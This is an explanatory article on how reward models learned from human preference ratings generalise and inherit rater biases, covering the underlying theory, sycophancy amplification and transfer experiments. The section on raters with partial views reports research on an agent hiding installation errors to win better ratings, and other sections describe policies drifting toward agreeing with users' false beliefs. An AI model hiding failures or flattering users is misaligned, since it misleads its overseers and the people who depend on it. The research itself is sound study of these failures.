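# How reward models trained on human ratings behave outside the rated domains, and the systematic errors in the ratings

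## How human ratings become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to prompts, and its scores are meant to predict which response human raters would prefer. Developers of AI assistants build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. The reward model learns from a limited number of these choices and then scores responses that no person has read. This can go wrong in two ways. First, the ratings may cover recipes and emails but not tax law, so the score for a tax answer is a guess based on other subjects. Second, the raters may have favoured something other than quality, such as length, and the model learns the same preference.

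Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models common. The main early reference in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to teach agents to play Atari games. OpenAI introduced the three-stage recipe for language models with InstructGPT in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT at the end of that year made RLHF famous.

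### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. They first fine-tune it on example questions paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text.

Next, developers collect preference data, which are records of which response to a prompt a rater chose. Raters typically see one prompt and two responses. They often answer on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", but developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Meta used the strength to train Llama 2's reward models, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at larger scale. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The chosen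 response is only the one the rater preferred, and as Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong.

Developers then fit the reward model to these pairs, usually starting from the fine-tuned language model itself. In the last stage the policy, which is the language model under training, writes responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A frozen copy of the policy from before this stage serves as a reference point. In its usual form, the quantity that training pushes up is

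r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability that the policy writes y, and π_ref(y | x) the same probability for the frozen copy. The number β sets how much drift costs. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 1,000 times likelier to write a certain response than it was at the start. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.69 points, and a change of that size pays only if the response outscores the alternatives by about as much. Developers accept this brake because the score is a stand-in for quality, and a policy that chases it hard enough ends up with rising scores and falling quality, a failure known as over-optimisation.

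A reward model can also improve answers without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item in a contest a hidden strength and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of each response is e raised to the power of its score, this becomes

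P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the score gap is 0, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and if A scores 1 point higher, it predicts a 73% chance.

Training then looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

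loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

| Score gap r(A) − r(B) | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is high when the reward model is confidently wrong, but falls only slightly as a correct prediction becomes more confident. Once the preferred response scores 3 points above the other, further training on that pair barely changes the model.

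The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so if a poem scores 4 and a proof written for a different prompt scores 2, the scores don't rank the poem above the proof. The loss also has no term for prompts that nobody rated, so the model's scores on those prompts are a by-product of the weights it learned from rated ones.

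### Scalar, generative and implicit rewards

The standard design is a scalar reward model. To build one, developers replace the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a small linear layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. The reward model is quick to run but produces no explanation of the number.

A generative reward model writes a judgement before it gives a score or verdict. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model prompted to compare two answers, explain the comparison and choose between them. Others are built for the purpose. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe one that checks a mathematical solution step by step in writing, then uses the probability of the word "Yes" as its score. Reports differ on whether the writing helps.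 Lambert reports that generative models tend to trail scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks, whereas Liu and colleagues find that in some reasoning tasks they typically beat scalar models built on the same base, especially at picking the best of several sampled answers. Both findings can be true, because working through a problem in writing should help more with checking a proof than with judging the tone of a condolence letter. Writing the judgement also takes time, and language models are inconsistent judges that tend to prefer their own responses.

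Many recent generative reward models score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt at hand. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and looser principles about clarity and engaging language. An outsider can read a rubric to see what the score rewards, but if the rubric leaves out something important, a poor response may still meet every criterion.

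Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs directly, with the same Bradley–Terry loss, and puts in the place of the score the quantity

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

A response thus has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the frozen copy. With β at 0.1, for one response to score 1 point higher than another, its ratio of trained to frozen probability must be e^10, or about 22,000, times the other's. Small differences per token can add up to this gap, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words or word fragments that the model writes one at a time). Over 200 tokens, an average difference of 5% per token is enough.

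Work on mathematics and code uses two other kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns from final answers labeled right or wrong and predicts whether a solution will end up correct, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Neither is usually trained on preferences between two answers, but both can still misjudge problems unlike those in their training data.

### Four ways the data can shift

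A distribution shift is a difference between the data a reward model was trained on and the data it scores. The term covers at least four situations, which need different remedies.

A reward model trained on ratings of everyday chat may have to score responses on other subjects, such as medical advice or Swahili poetry. The questions may also differ in difficulty from the rated ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models, especially scalar ones, lose accuracy when the domain or the difficulty of the questions changes.

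The style or source of the responses can also change while the subject stays the same. Every language model has habits of phrasing and layout, and a reward model trained on one model family's responses may score another's inaccurately. Developers therefore want raters to compare responses from the model they are about to train, or a closely related one. Lambert cites research in which such data worked much better than popular public datasets that combine responses from many models, though he adds that there is little public documentation on this point.

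The standard for judging responses changes when the raters and instructions change, even if the prompts and responses are identical. A reward model can therefore predict its own raters perfectly and still be wrong about other people's preferences. Users of the finished product have never seen the long documents that tell paid annotators what to prioritize and how to handle corner cases. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, has also asked whether the person who wrote the prompt should rate the answer, since people may reward an answer for agreeing with them.

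The last shift comes from training. At the start, the policy writes the kind of response that raters compared. Each update moves it towards responses that score well, and so towards ones that are rarer in the preference data or absent from it. The KL penalty slows this movement. Developers can also collect new ratings as the policy changes, and Llama 2's developers collected theirs in 14 stages. This is the only one of the four shifts that a developer cannot avoid by choosing the initial data well, because the responses do not exist when that data is collected.

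### Extrapolation error and systematic rater bias

An extrapolation error is a wrong score on a kind of output that nobody rated. It can happen even if every rating was correct. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared explicit reward models, which have the linear layer described above, with the implicit rewards of language models. The two kinds can share the training data, the loss and the underlying language model, and differ only in how they compute the score, so the ratings cannot explain a difference in how well they generalise. The implicit ones generalised worse, especially on data unlike the training data, mainly because they relied more on superficial token-level cues. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already reported a consistent gap in the same direction, for English-language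 models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Systematic rater bias is a tendency to favour a feature for reasons other than quality. For example, if raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the longer answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. Random carelessness instead shrinks the gap between good and bad answers. If raters prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time but then press the wrong button one time in five, the recorded preference drops to 74% and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0. The better answer still scores higher, and more ratings help to identify it.

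When a reward model gives a wrong score, a natural first check is whether the raters would have given the same one. If they would not, the obvious remedy is to collect ratings from the field the data missed. If they would, the developer needs different raters, different instructions, or a correction applied afterwards. The two failures can also combine. For example, a model that learned from chat ratings to score longer responses higher may do the same in legal drafting, where no rater ever expressed that preference.

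### Where human ratings still enter training

In 2022 human ratings supplied nearly all of the reward signal, but they no longer do. For mathematics and programming, developers now rely on verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test or a known answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as an extension of this approach to open-ended tasks, but one that depends strongly on the AI model that applies them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that large-scale training now uses rubrics, generative judges and programmatic checks.

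Cost explains much of the shift from human to AI preferences. One human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent, according to Lambert's figures for 2026. Yet Lambert finds that human preference data has been replaced less than human-written example answers, which synthetic text has largely displaced. Academic studies report that AI preferences perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA has combined human preferences with AI feedback for its Nemotron models, and other work sends the hard comparisons to people and the rest to an AI model.

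His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI-generated preferences are low in noise but high in bias. This is best read as a comparison between the two sources, because the same book warns that human preference data carry biases towards verbosity, certain formatting and sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy), and that these can pass into the finished model.

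Newer methods also rely on human choices, though less visibly. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers systems that handle images as well as text, starts from labelled preference pairs. A model drafts five candidate rubrics for each pair by default, and a checker tests whether each rubric leads to the same choice the rater made. Rubrics that fail are revised or thrown out. This guards against rubrics the model made up, but if the rater chose the longer answer for its length, a rubric that rewards length passes the test. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) writes rubrics from the instruction alone and judges each response without access to the label or the rival response. It then uses the preference labels only to select the examples whose scores agree with them, so the raters' choices don't shape the criteria but still affect which examples the model learns from.

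Companies disclose little about how they use human ratings. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but that passage does not explain how the selections are used in training. Anthropic's October model reports (2026) add that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include users' feedback. The balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public, and according to Lambert, no developer of an open model has yet released both its full human preference data and an account of how it collected them.

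## What theory says about scores outside the rated data

Even unlimited accurate ratings may not determine how a reward model scores kinds of responses that were never rated. Suppose that in every rated pair, one response is correct and fluent and the other is wrong and clumsy, and that a reward model gives w points for being correct and 1 − w points for being fluent. For any w, the better response scores 1 and the worse one 0, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the better response is preferred, and its loss is the same. The ratings therefore determine the sum of the two weights but not w. Yet w determines which response scores higher when the model compares a clumsy correct answer, which scores w, with a fluent wrong one, which scores 1 − w.

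| Weight on correctness | Weight on fluency | Score gap on every rated pair | Clumsy correct answer minus fluent wrong one | Predicted preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.8 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.8 | 31% |

A developer who tested these three reward models on fresh pairs from the same source would find no difference between them.

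Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this. The Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the mismatch between the raters' choice rates and the model's predictions, averaged over the pairs that raters compared. If some set of scores reproduces the choice rates exactly, training on unlimited data finds scores that do so on almost every compared pair. The theorem gives no guarantee for any other pair.

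How much the compared pairs reveal about other pairs depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity. For any two candidate reward models, one can compute the ratio of their disagreement on the compared pairs to their disagreement on the responses that matter at test time. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of this ratio. In the example it is 0, because two weightings can agree on every rated pair and still disagree about the fluent wrong answer. The bound on the reward model's error is proportional to 1 divided by connectivity, so a connectivity of 0 gives no bound.

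A few informative pairs change this. When scores are weighted sums of features, as here, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together across the compared pairs. If 1% of the rated pairs compare a clumsy correct answer with a fluent wrong one, that eigenvalue rises from 0 to 0.02. It would be 1 with an even mix of the two kinds of pair. So 1% is enough to determine the weights given enough rated pairs, although the bound is about 50 times looser than with the even mix. The bound describes the worst case. In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy.

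### Why low training error is not enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues argue that a reward model's low training error does not guarantee a good policy. A bound on the damage helps to show which assumptions this needs. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

| average score − average true quality | ≤ C × √L

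where both averages are over the trained policy's responses. L is the reward model's mean squared error on the rated distribution, and C measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. To compute C, work out how many times likelier each prompt and response is under the policy than in the rated data, square the ratios, average them over the rated data and take the square root. If nothing has shifted, C is 1.

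Suppose that scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1. One in 100 rated responses is worthless but gets a score of 1 from the reward model, and the rest have a true quality of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. L is then 0.01 and √L is 0.1, so the reward model looks good. For a policy that writes only the worthless kind of response, C is √(0.01 × 100²), or 10, so the bound C√L is 1, which equals the actual error. If one in 10,000 rated responses is worthless, √L falls to 0.01 and C rises to 100, so the bound is still 1.

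The example assumes only that the reward model overrates some kind of response that is rare in the rated data, and that nothing stops training from moving the policy toward that kind. This can happen at any training error above zero, however small. If nobody rated the worthless kind, it can happen even at zero training error, and C is infinite.

The KL penalty restricts how far the policy moves, which protects well against very rare kinds of response but poorly against moderately rare ones. Suppose β is 0.1 and the frozen copy writes responses in the same proportions as the rated data. If the worthless kind starts at 1% of responses, the policy with the highest penalised score writes it 60% of the time. If it starts at one in 10,000, that share is only about 1.5%. In the first case, the average score rises from 0.51 to 0.80 while average quality falls from 0.50 to 0.20, a small version of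 the over-optimisation that researchers have measured in training experiments.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in responses. If 1% of the rated prompts concern law but half of the users' prompts do, the prompt factor is about 5 even if the policy has not changed. If none of the rated prompts concern law, the prompt factor is infinite.

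These are upper bounds on the error, and real reward models may have much smaller errors. A developer cannot simply look up L, because it depends on how scores differ from true quality, and preference data do not contain true quality.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves a more favourable result for data that cover the relevant features. The bound on the policy's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves the bound. The theorem depends on this coverage, which is missing in an unrated domain.

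### What pretraining may add

The theorems do not distinguish between reward models that fit the ratings, but training favours some over others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists this implicit preference of the training algorithm as one of the organising questions of deep learning theory. Suppose a linear layer reads two equally strong features, correctness and fluency, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, then raises both equally, so a fluent wrong answer gets the same score as a clumsy correct one.

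If the underlying language model represents fluency twice as strongly as correctness, each training step raises the fluency weight twice as fast. That weight also multiplies a feature twice as large, so fluency ends up with 80% of the score. Correctness gets 80% if the language model represents it twice as strongly instead. Pretraining can therefore help or hurt, depending on which features it has made prominent. Developers of real reward models usually train the whole network, so these percentages would not carry over, but the outcome still depends on more than the ratings.

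Pukdee and colleagues provide some evidence that the help is real. They trained only a linear layer on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fixed internal features, using 10,000 pairs from one of four preference datasets for each version. They then tested every version on the same general-purpose instructions. Training on UltraFeedback, the dataset that matched the test, gave a pairwise accuracy of 82%. Two datasets that emphasise safety comparisons, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave 74% and 75%.

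The mismatch lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points, but accuracy stayed far above the 50% expected by chance. Without a comparison against untrained features, it is unclear how much of this above-chance accuracy comes from pretraining and how much from overlap between the datasets. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

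### Why more ratings do not remove a shared bias

Coverage does not help if raters tend to favour the worse answer. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 0.5 points, but raters add 0.8 points to the longer one for its length. They then value the longer answer 0.3 points more, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they choose it σ(0.3), or 57%, of the time. The loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 57%, so its scores converge on a gap of 0.3 in favour of the worse answer.

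More data make this outcome more certain. With 100 ratings of the pair, a majority would still favour the better answer about 5% of the time by luck, but with 10,000 ratings this would almost never happen.

The ratings would look the same if the longer answer really were better by 0.3, so a developer needs outside information to recognise the mistake, such as expert judgements of which answers are correct.

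This calculation assumes that the bias is simply added to quality and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Real choices may not follow it. For example, raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then converges on the closest fit the formula allows. Even with 131,072 simulated comparisons, the predicted choice rates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average when choices did not follow the formula, against 2.8 points when they did.

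### When optimisation increases agreement with the user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace one bias from the raters to the policy. When the user states a false belief in a prompt, each possible response either agrees with the belief or corrects it. The share of agreeing responses before training is p.

Training with the KL penalty has a known ideal solution. The best policy takes each response's original probability, multiplies it by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let m₁ be the average multiplier among agreeing responses and m₀ the average among correcting ones. After rescaling, the share of agreeing responses is

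p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Subtracting the original share p gives

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

If the policy wrote both kinds of response before training, every part of this expression except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For example, if every agreeing response scores 0.5 points more than every correcting one and β is 0.25, m₁ is e², or about 7.4, times m₀. A policy that agreed 30% of the time before training would then agree about 76% of the time afterward.

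When optimisation is weak (β is large), e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average score than other responses.

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly, the score gap (the agreeing response's score minus the correcting response's) equals the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing response. The average score gap is the average of these log-odds over all such pairs, so weak optimisation increases sycophancy when that average is positive.

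Even when raters choose agreement over correction in most comparisons, the strength of optimisation can determine whether a policy becomes more or less sycophantic. Suppose that 80% of agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are so servile that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.6, or about −0.24. Very weak optimisation would therefore make the policy slightly less sycophantic. With β at 1, the agreeing responses that raters like dominate, and a policy that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 65% of the time.

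Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes if, after pretraining, the original policy gives the correct facts high probability and almost never agrees, because p(1 − p) is then close to 0. This holds only when optimization pressure is moderate. With the same 0.5-point gap and β at 0.25, a policy that agreed 1% of the time would rise to 7%, but under the stronger pressure of β at 0.1 it would rise to 60%.

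The result is similar for best-of-n, except that only a response's rank matters. Its chance of selection grows in proportion to q^(n−1), where q is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than it does.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. The two sets of responses were generated with different instructions, so part of the score gap may reflect tone rather than agreement.

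The proof assumes unlimited ratings, a reward model that can assign any score to any response, and training that reaches the exact optimum. If choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the conclusion is guaranteed only if the raters' bias exceeds the reward model's average error by a certain margin. The theorem takes the raters' bias as given, so audits of preference datasets have to measure it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is largest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person may share the mistake, but they have not tested this.

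### Differences between raters that the data do not record

The analysis so far assumes that all raters want the same thing. When they want different things, a reward model trained without rater identities has to combine their preferences somehow. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any unrecorded influence on the ratings, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received or a lapse of judgement.

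In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of raters find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth +20. The information is worth 3.2 on average, but answers that include it lose 80% of their comparisons with answers that don't, and the reward model scores them about 1.4 points lower.

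Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited ratings of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses. This can produce a ranking that contradicts the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so it averages 70%. The reward model therefore scores B higher, but it would have scored A higher if the developer had left C out of the data. A response's score thus depends on which responses it is compared with, even when raters' opinions stay the same.

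No way of fitting the same data can solve this in general, because a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. In the grant example, the ratings would be identical if the information were worth only +0.5 to the poorer students, but its average value would then be −0.7. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only comparisons gets the ranking by average value wrong in some cases. They also show that this ranking is correct, under mild conditions, if the hidden differences amount to random noise of the same kind for every response.

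Their case study shows hidden context in a real dataset. Raters of one half of HH-RLHF judged which response was more helpful, and raters of the other half judged which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the one trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for the one trained on both. These results fit the theory, but they do not prove that Borda counting produced them, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each response separately. The theorem also covers only responses that raters compared, so it does not predict how a merged preference extends to an unrated domain.

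### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters of an AI agent's work often see only a log or a final report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log has no message about a package, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the rater values a visible failure at −3, a hidden one at −5 and a skipped installation at 0. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure values the log with no message at −1, which is higher than the −3 for a visible failure. Hiding the error gets the agent a higher rating as long as the rater puts that chance below 60%.

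The rater's estimate of the value of any course of events equals its true value plus any overestimate minus any underestimate. Standard training maximises this estimate. If the resulting policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, it must involve more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation* and the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*. In overjustification, the policy sacrifices some true value to make its work look good, for example by filling the log with detail that the rater would prefer not to read.

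The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that ratings are unlimited, and that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula according to what they believe happened. It also applies to DPO. It shows what form the failure must take when the two policies differ, but not how often they differ or how much is lost.

If raters see everything and their choice rates for every possible pair are known, those rates determine the value of each course of events up to a constant. If raters see only part of what happens, the rates may not determine these values, even if the developer knows exactly what the raters believe. In the installation example, a successful run produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can learn only an average of the two values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can recover the right values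 in such cases without further assumptions or built-in tendencies. Pretraining might supply some of these, but the theorem does not cover that possibility.

In other cases the ambiguity disappears. In four small simulations where standard training chose a suboptimal action, accounting for the rater's limited view led to the best action in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method required the rater's exact beliefs about the events behind each log. They doubt that people form such detailed beliefs in complex environments, and suggest instead modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

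## Experiments that change the subject matter

A reward model may score answers well on subjects that nobody rated, though theory doesn't guarantee it. To find out, researchers train a reward model on one subject and test it on another where they know the right answers. Accuracy on the new subject is often well above chance. The worst failures occur when a feature that was associated with good answers in training is associated with bad ones in the test.

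### The GENIES tests

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually broad set of tests in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. People can't directly check whether a reward model is right about work that is too hard for them to judge, so the researchers proposed testing reward models on changes between training and test data where people can still check the model's judgments. They assembled 69 such changes, each with a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing.

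For each change, they fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 650 source examples. In most examples, one response followed the instruction and the other clearly did not. They then counted how often the resulting reward model gave the better response in the target dataset the higher score.

Most of the labels did not come from human raters. ChatGPT wrote some or all of the material in 57 of 68 datasets, and the researchers often asked it for bad responses that were hard to recognise as bad. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with about 94% of the labels. The tests therefore show little about rater bias, but they are useful for studying extrapolation error because most of the labels were right.

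Low accuracy on a new subject can have two causes. The underlying language model may know too little about the subject, or it may know enough but the training on another subject failed to draw that knowledge out. To separate the two, Clymer and colleagues define a measure called elicitation:

El = S / T

S is a language model's accuracy on the target after training on the source, and T is the same model's accuracy after training on the target. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time (a caption in the paper's appendix gives 90%). Its elicitation was 87%, which implies that T was about 97%. Training on the history questions instead would have added only about 13 percentage points.

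Elicitation was also good in other experiments. It was 96% when a model trained on ordinary Python judged programs written in Python with altered syntax, and 75% when a model trained on easy pattern puzzles judged much harder ones.

Clymer and colleagues also built shifts to expose particular mistakes. One of their prompts, simplified, is an instruction to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. The reward model, trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions, often scored the answer in capitals higher than the one that followed the instruction.

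A model trained on maths problems picked the obedient answer to such prompts 45.6% of the time, while the same language model reached 91.9% after training on prompts of this kind. The maths-trained model's elicitation was therefore 0.456 / 0.919, or 50%. Random guessing would have given 0.5 / 0.919, or 54%. The table shows this result and four others. Its last column gives the language model's accuracy before any fine-tuning, when it picks the response to which it assigns a higher probability.

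| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (S) | Accuracy after training on the target (T) | Elicitation | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Rewards offered for disobeying | 46% | 92% | 50% | 48% |
| Python code | Common misconceptions | 59% | 94% | 63% | 41% |
| Python code | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% | 45% | 18% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 100% | 13% | 37% |
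| Pattern puzzles | Responses that repeat a user's mistake | 94% | 97% | 98% | 52% |

The model trained on code did well on US history but was only 59% accurate at telling true answers from popular misconceptions. When the prompt asked for a wrong answer, it usually scored the correct one higher. The model trained on puzzles scored the tempting wrong answer higher 87% of the time, but it almost never gave the higher score to a response that repeated a user's mistake. A single figure for accuracy on new subjects would not describe any of these cases well.

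Larger models did better when only the subject, difficulty or format changed. But on the shifts designed to expose mistakes, average accuracy did not rise between 3 and 30 billion parameters. That range of sizes is too narrow, and the models are too old, to predict how today's much larger reward models would do on the same tests.

### What the untuned model already found likely

Clymer and colleagues counted a response as likelier if a language model gave it a higher average log-probability per token, which is equivalent to lower perplexity. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of picking the likelier response had a correlation of 0.7 with the fine-tuned reward model's accuracy.

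The reward model and the untuned model also tended to make the same mistakes. They agreed on 70% of the test examples, while the reward model was right on only 66% on average, so it was better at predicting the untuned model's choice than at its assigned task. Differences in ability do not explain this, because T was close to 100% on most targets and had almost no correlation with the reward model's accuracy.

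The result is odd because a reward model has no built-in preference for likely text. The layer that produces its score starts with random weights, and swapping the labels "good" and "bad" in the training data would reverse the scores. A simple explanation is that the reward model learned to use likelihood as a shortcut for quality. In the source datasets for the experiments that changed subject, difficulty and format, the better response was also the more likely one 78% of the time.

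Clymer and colleagues doubt this explanation for two reasons. First, if a reward model had learned the shortcut, it should share more mistakes with the untuned model when the shortcut works better on the training data. The correlation between shared mistakes and how well the shortcut worked was only 0.2. Second, they trained reward models on datasets where the better response was usually the less likely one. Those models should have learned the reverse shortcut and done worst on targets where the likelier response was right. Instead, their performance was uncorrelated with how often the likelier response was right. Clymer and colleagues do not consider the idea entirely refuted, because some of these datasets were so narrow that a model could have learned other shortcuts, such as favoring words that recur in all the good responses.

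 The shortcut may therefore still play some part.

Clymer and colleagues propose instead that pretraining makes some features, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, more prominent than others. On this account, a reward model picks up these features because they are easy to find, and likely text tends to have them too. This resembles a linear layer giving most of its weight to whichever feature the language model represents most strongly. They call their evidence for this explanation weak.

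Later work provides more evidence that pretraining affects scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama differ systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma, and traces the differences to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to words. The differences persisted in new reward models trained on the same amount of data from the same source. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models, whatever their training data, rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. In both cases, training on ratings did not remove the base model's influence on the score, though neither result concerns a change of subject.

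### What CodeScaler's gains outside code mean

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report what looks like transfer from code to other subjects. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 52,574 pairs of programs. In each pair, one program passed all its unit tests and the other failed at least one. They added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem.

They compared the result with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs in four areas.

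| Area | Skywork | CodeScaler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.6% | 83.0% | +2.4 |
| Maths | 75.0% | 79.9% | +4.9 |
| Code | 73.6% | 76.9% | +3.3 |
| Safety | 96.5% | 96.4% | −0.1 |

Zhu and colleagues call the gains in chat and maths surprising because they trained CodeScaler only on code. They conclude that learning to judge code improves judgement in general. According to the paper's appendix, however, CodeScaler started from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model they compared it with. It could already judge chat, maths and safety before they trained it on code.

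The comparison therefore measures what extra training on code does to a general reward model. The result is still useful, because narrow training could have damaged the model's judgement elsewhere, and on this benchmark it did not. But it does not show that ratings of code alone would produce 83% accuracy on chat. Testing that would require starting from a language model with no preference training. To attribute the result to code in particular, researchers would also need a control model with the same amount of extra training on another subject.

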